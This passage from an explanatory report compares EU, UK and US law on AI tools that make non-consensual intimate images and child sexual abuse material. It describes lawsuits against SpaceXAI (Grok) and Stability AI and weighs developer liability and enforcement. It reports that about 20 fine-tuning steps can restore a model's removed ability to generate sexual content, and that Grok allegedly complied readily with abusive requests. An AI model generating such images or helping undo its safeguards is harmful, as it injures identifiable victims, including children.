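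| Adapter made for abuse | Banned if it counts as an AI system on the market | Crime to make or supply for NCII, and to possess for CSAM once that offence takes effect | No specific ban on the file |
| Hosted tool that can undress people | Banned if this is its purpose or if it lacks adequate safeguards | Crime to supply if a reasonable person would see this as its purpose | No specific ban, but platforms must remove reported images |
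| Private copy on a home computer | AI Act doesn't apply to personal use, but national criminal law may | Legal to keep a general model, but a crime to make NCII or CSAM with it | Crime to make CSAM of a real child, but not to make NCII of an adult and keep it private |

The EU and UK laws differ most in how they treat an ordinary photo editor that can also be used to undress a person in a photo. Under the EU ban, its provider can be liable for leaving out safeguards even if the editor's purpose is harmless. A UK prosecutor has to show that people would reasonably see the editor as a tool for making fake intimate images. That could be hard if the operator advertises it for holiday photos, at least until the operator has ignored many reports of abuse.

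UK law is stricter than US law about adapters. It applies to a single file, whether or not the creator charges for it, and possessing a CSAM adapter will be enough for a conviction. In the US, prosecutors can still charge someone who trained an adapter on real abuse images with possessing those images, but they have no such charge if the adapter was trained on ordinary photographs of an adult.

No law in the table forbids a person from keeping a general image model at home. The EU ban covers using a system to make NCII or CSAM, but the AI Act's duties for users exclude purely personal, non-professional activity, so member states have to rely on criminal law for personal use. Police are most likely to discover these cases when the user shares a picture, a victim reports it, or they find the files while searching for something else.

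### The lawsuit against SpaceXAI and Stability AI

In the US, victims are testing whether older laws on negligence and defective products apply to image generators. On 16 March 2026, three people sued Elon Musk's company xAI in a federal court in California, according to Lieff Cabraser's *AI-generated Child Pornography Deepfake Litigation* (2026). They allege that people used xAI's chatbot Grok to turn photographs of them into CSAM. In July, two more plaintiffs joined, and the group added Stability AI as a defendant. By then xAI had merged with Musk's rocket company and become SpaceXAI.

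The plaintiffs accuse the companies of negligence, defective design, creating a public nuisance, producing CSAM and benefiting from sex trafficking ventures. They want money and better safeguards. Neither company responded to NPR's requests for comment. The case was still at an early stage in July, and the plaintiffs have not proved their allegations.

The accusations against SpaceXAI concern a service the company ran itself. According to the complaint, one plaintiff's stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos from a single photograph of her as a child. The plaintiffs say the company sent the national centre only one report about her, without the images or his internet address, and failed to provide the address when officials asked. If this is true, the company had information it could have used to stop him.

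Stability AI had no such information. The plaintiffs allege that an app on one perpetrator's phone relied on the company's image-generation tools. They also allege that the company could have limited its models' ability to make CSAM but chose not to in later releases. They point to Stable Diffusion 2.0, which the company trained on filtered images and which was unpopular. Their lawyer, Annika Martin, argues that the company then dropped those safeguards to win users back.

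Research offers some support for this argument. In Gandikota and colleagues' test, Stable Diffusion 2.0 produced about half as many nude images as version 1.4. NPR cites another study in which a newer Stability AI model produced a larger share of sexual content than version 2. But even with filtering, version 2.0 still produced hundreds of nude images in the first test, so filtering alone might not have prevented the abuse in this case. And if the app used an older model, decisions about later releases couldn't have caused the harm.

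Stability AI could argue that it didn't know about the perpetrator and that his crime, or the app maker's choices, caused the harm. Both companies might also invoke Section 230, the US law that protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. It is uncertain whether this law covers pictures generated by a company's own model. It is especially hard to apply to Stability AI, because the plaintiffs are suing over the design of a product it released rather than content it hosted.

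CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos* describes a separate class action in which victims of earlier abuse accuse xAI of training Grok on real images and videos of that abuse. This claim could also matter for open-weight developers, because it concerns what a company did before release and doesn't depend on what users did later.

### Should developers be liable for misuse?

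The best argument for holding developers liable is that some precautions are only practical before release. For example, a developer can clean the training data once, and this affects every copy of the model. Without developer liability, victims and police would have to pursue users one at a time, and many users are anonymous or can't pay damages. Liability would also give developers a financial reason to test for abuse before release.

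Developers cannot control how others change a model after its release. Even if a developer removes a model's ability to generate sexual content, as few as 20 training steps can largely restore it. If the law held developers responsible for every later change, no safeguard would be sufficient, and releasing any capable image model would be legally risky. A fairer rule would require reasonable precautions at release, and the EU's wording on technical modification comes close to this.

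Researchers worry about being prosecuted for their tests. In a House of Lords debate in November 2025, one speaker warned that testers could be liable if they created illegal images (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The UK's new Act therefore allows ministers to authorise testing under strict conditions. The government wants technology firms and child-safety charities to be able to check models before release (BBC, *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*). The EU permits testing for compliance with the CSAM ban where national law has a suitable defence.

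These exceptions only partly answer the objection. In the UK, ministers first have to make regulations, and an independent academic may find it harder to get permission than a large company does. Methods that inspect a model without generating pictures avoid the problem, but they can't yet replace every test.

Another objection is that strict rules would suppress lawful adult content. The EU ban does not cover fictional adults, and it allows pictures of real people who have given explicit consent. A provider of a tool for such pictures has to collect reliable evidence of consent. Even so, a developer that fears a large fine may find it easier to remove all nudity than to distinguish lawful pictures from abusive ones. Artists and medical illustrators would then lose uses that the law does not prohibit.

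The same caution could limit other kinds of expression. The European Parliament and Council defend the ban as proportionate because it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people and requires only reasonable safeguards from providers of general systems. US constitutional limits are tighter. In 2002, the Supreme Court struck down a broad ban on computer-generated child pornography, partly because the ban covered images that involved no real child. Laws about real victims or about supplying a tool for abuse are easier to defend than a ban on a general model.

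Developers also complain that words such as "reasonable" and "adequate" are vague. A small team can't easily tell whether its safeguards meet the standard until a regulator says they don't. But a rule that required a specific safeguard would become outdated. If a law had required the image checker that came with Stable Diffusion, developers could comply today with a program that stops only a small share of harmful images. Regulators could reduce the uncertainty by publishing test methods and examples of acceptable results, and updating them as safeguards improve.

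Many developers and uploaders live in other countries. The EU ban applies to a foreign company that places a system on the EU market, but collecting a fine from one with no European office may be difficult. The UK's nudification offence covers acts abroad by British nationals and UK organisations, and by UK residents if the act is also a crime where it took place. A regulator may have more success acting against the sites, app stores and payment companies that foreign developers depend on. Payment companies have already influenced Civitai.

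### Does enforcement change behaviour or move it?

Hosted services can change quickly when governments get involved. From late 2025 into early 2026, people used xAI's tools to make large numbers of pictures of women and children in bikinis or less. Countries including Indonesia, Malaysia and the UK opened investigations or imposed temporary bans. When NPR later asked chatbots to put a woman in a bikini, Google's and OpenAI's refused, and the free version of xAI's Grok returned an error. NPR's check was small and can't show how much of the change was due to governments rather than bad publicity.

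Action against dedicated nudification sites has had some effect too. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such sites in August 2024, and by June 2025 ten had gone offline or become unavailable in California. In Australia, a company withdrew several nudification services in November 2025 after a warning from the eSafety Commissioner. The services had been getting about 100,000 visits a month from Australia. Some users may have given up, but others could have moved to another site or hidden their location.

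There is better evidence that people move between online services. After Civitai's ban, users copied more than 5,000 of its deleted models to Hugging Face. In the Grok lawsuit, the plaintiffs' lawyer said police had told her client that the client's stepfather chose Grok because it complied with his requests more readily than other models did. If one company tightens its rules, people looking for abusive images may choose the most permissive service that remains.

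Moving to a private machine takes more effort than switching websites, because the user has to install software and find a suitable model. Fewer people probably do it, but nobody appears to have measured how many do either. Those who do move are harder to detect, since no company sees their prompts. They also gain access to adapters and can make as many pictures as their hardware allows. A law that drives away most casual users could therefore leave a smaller group that does more harm per person.

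The available counts of CSAM can't settle the question. The IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. It found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (IWF, 2026). Most of this increase came before the new rules on tools took effect, and part of it may reflect better detection. The figures also don't separate images made on hosted services from those made with local models. If police recorded which kind of tool each offender used, researchers could see whether the share of local models rises after a website closes.
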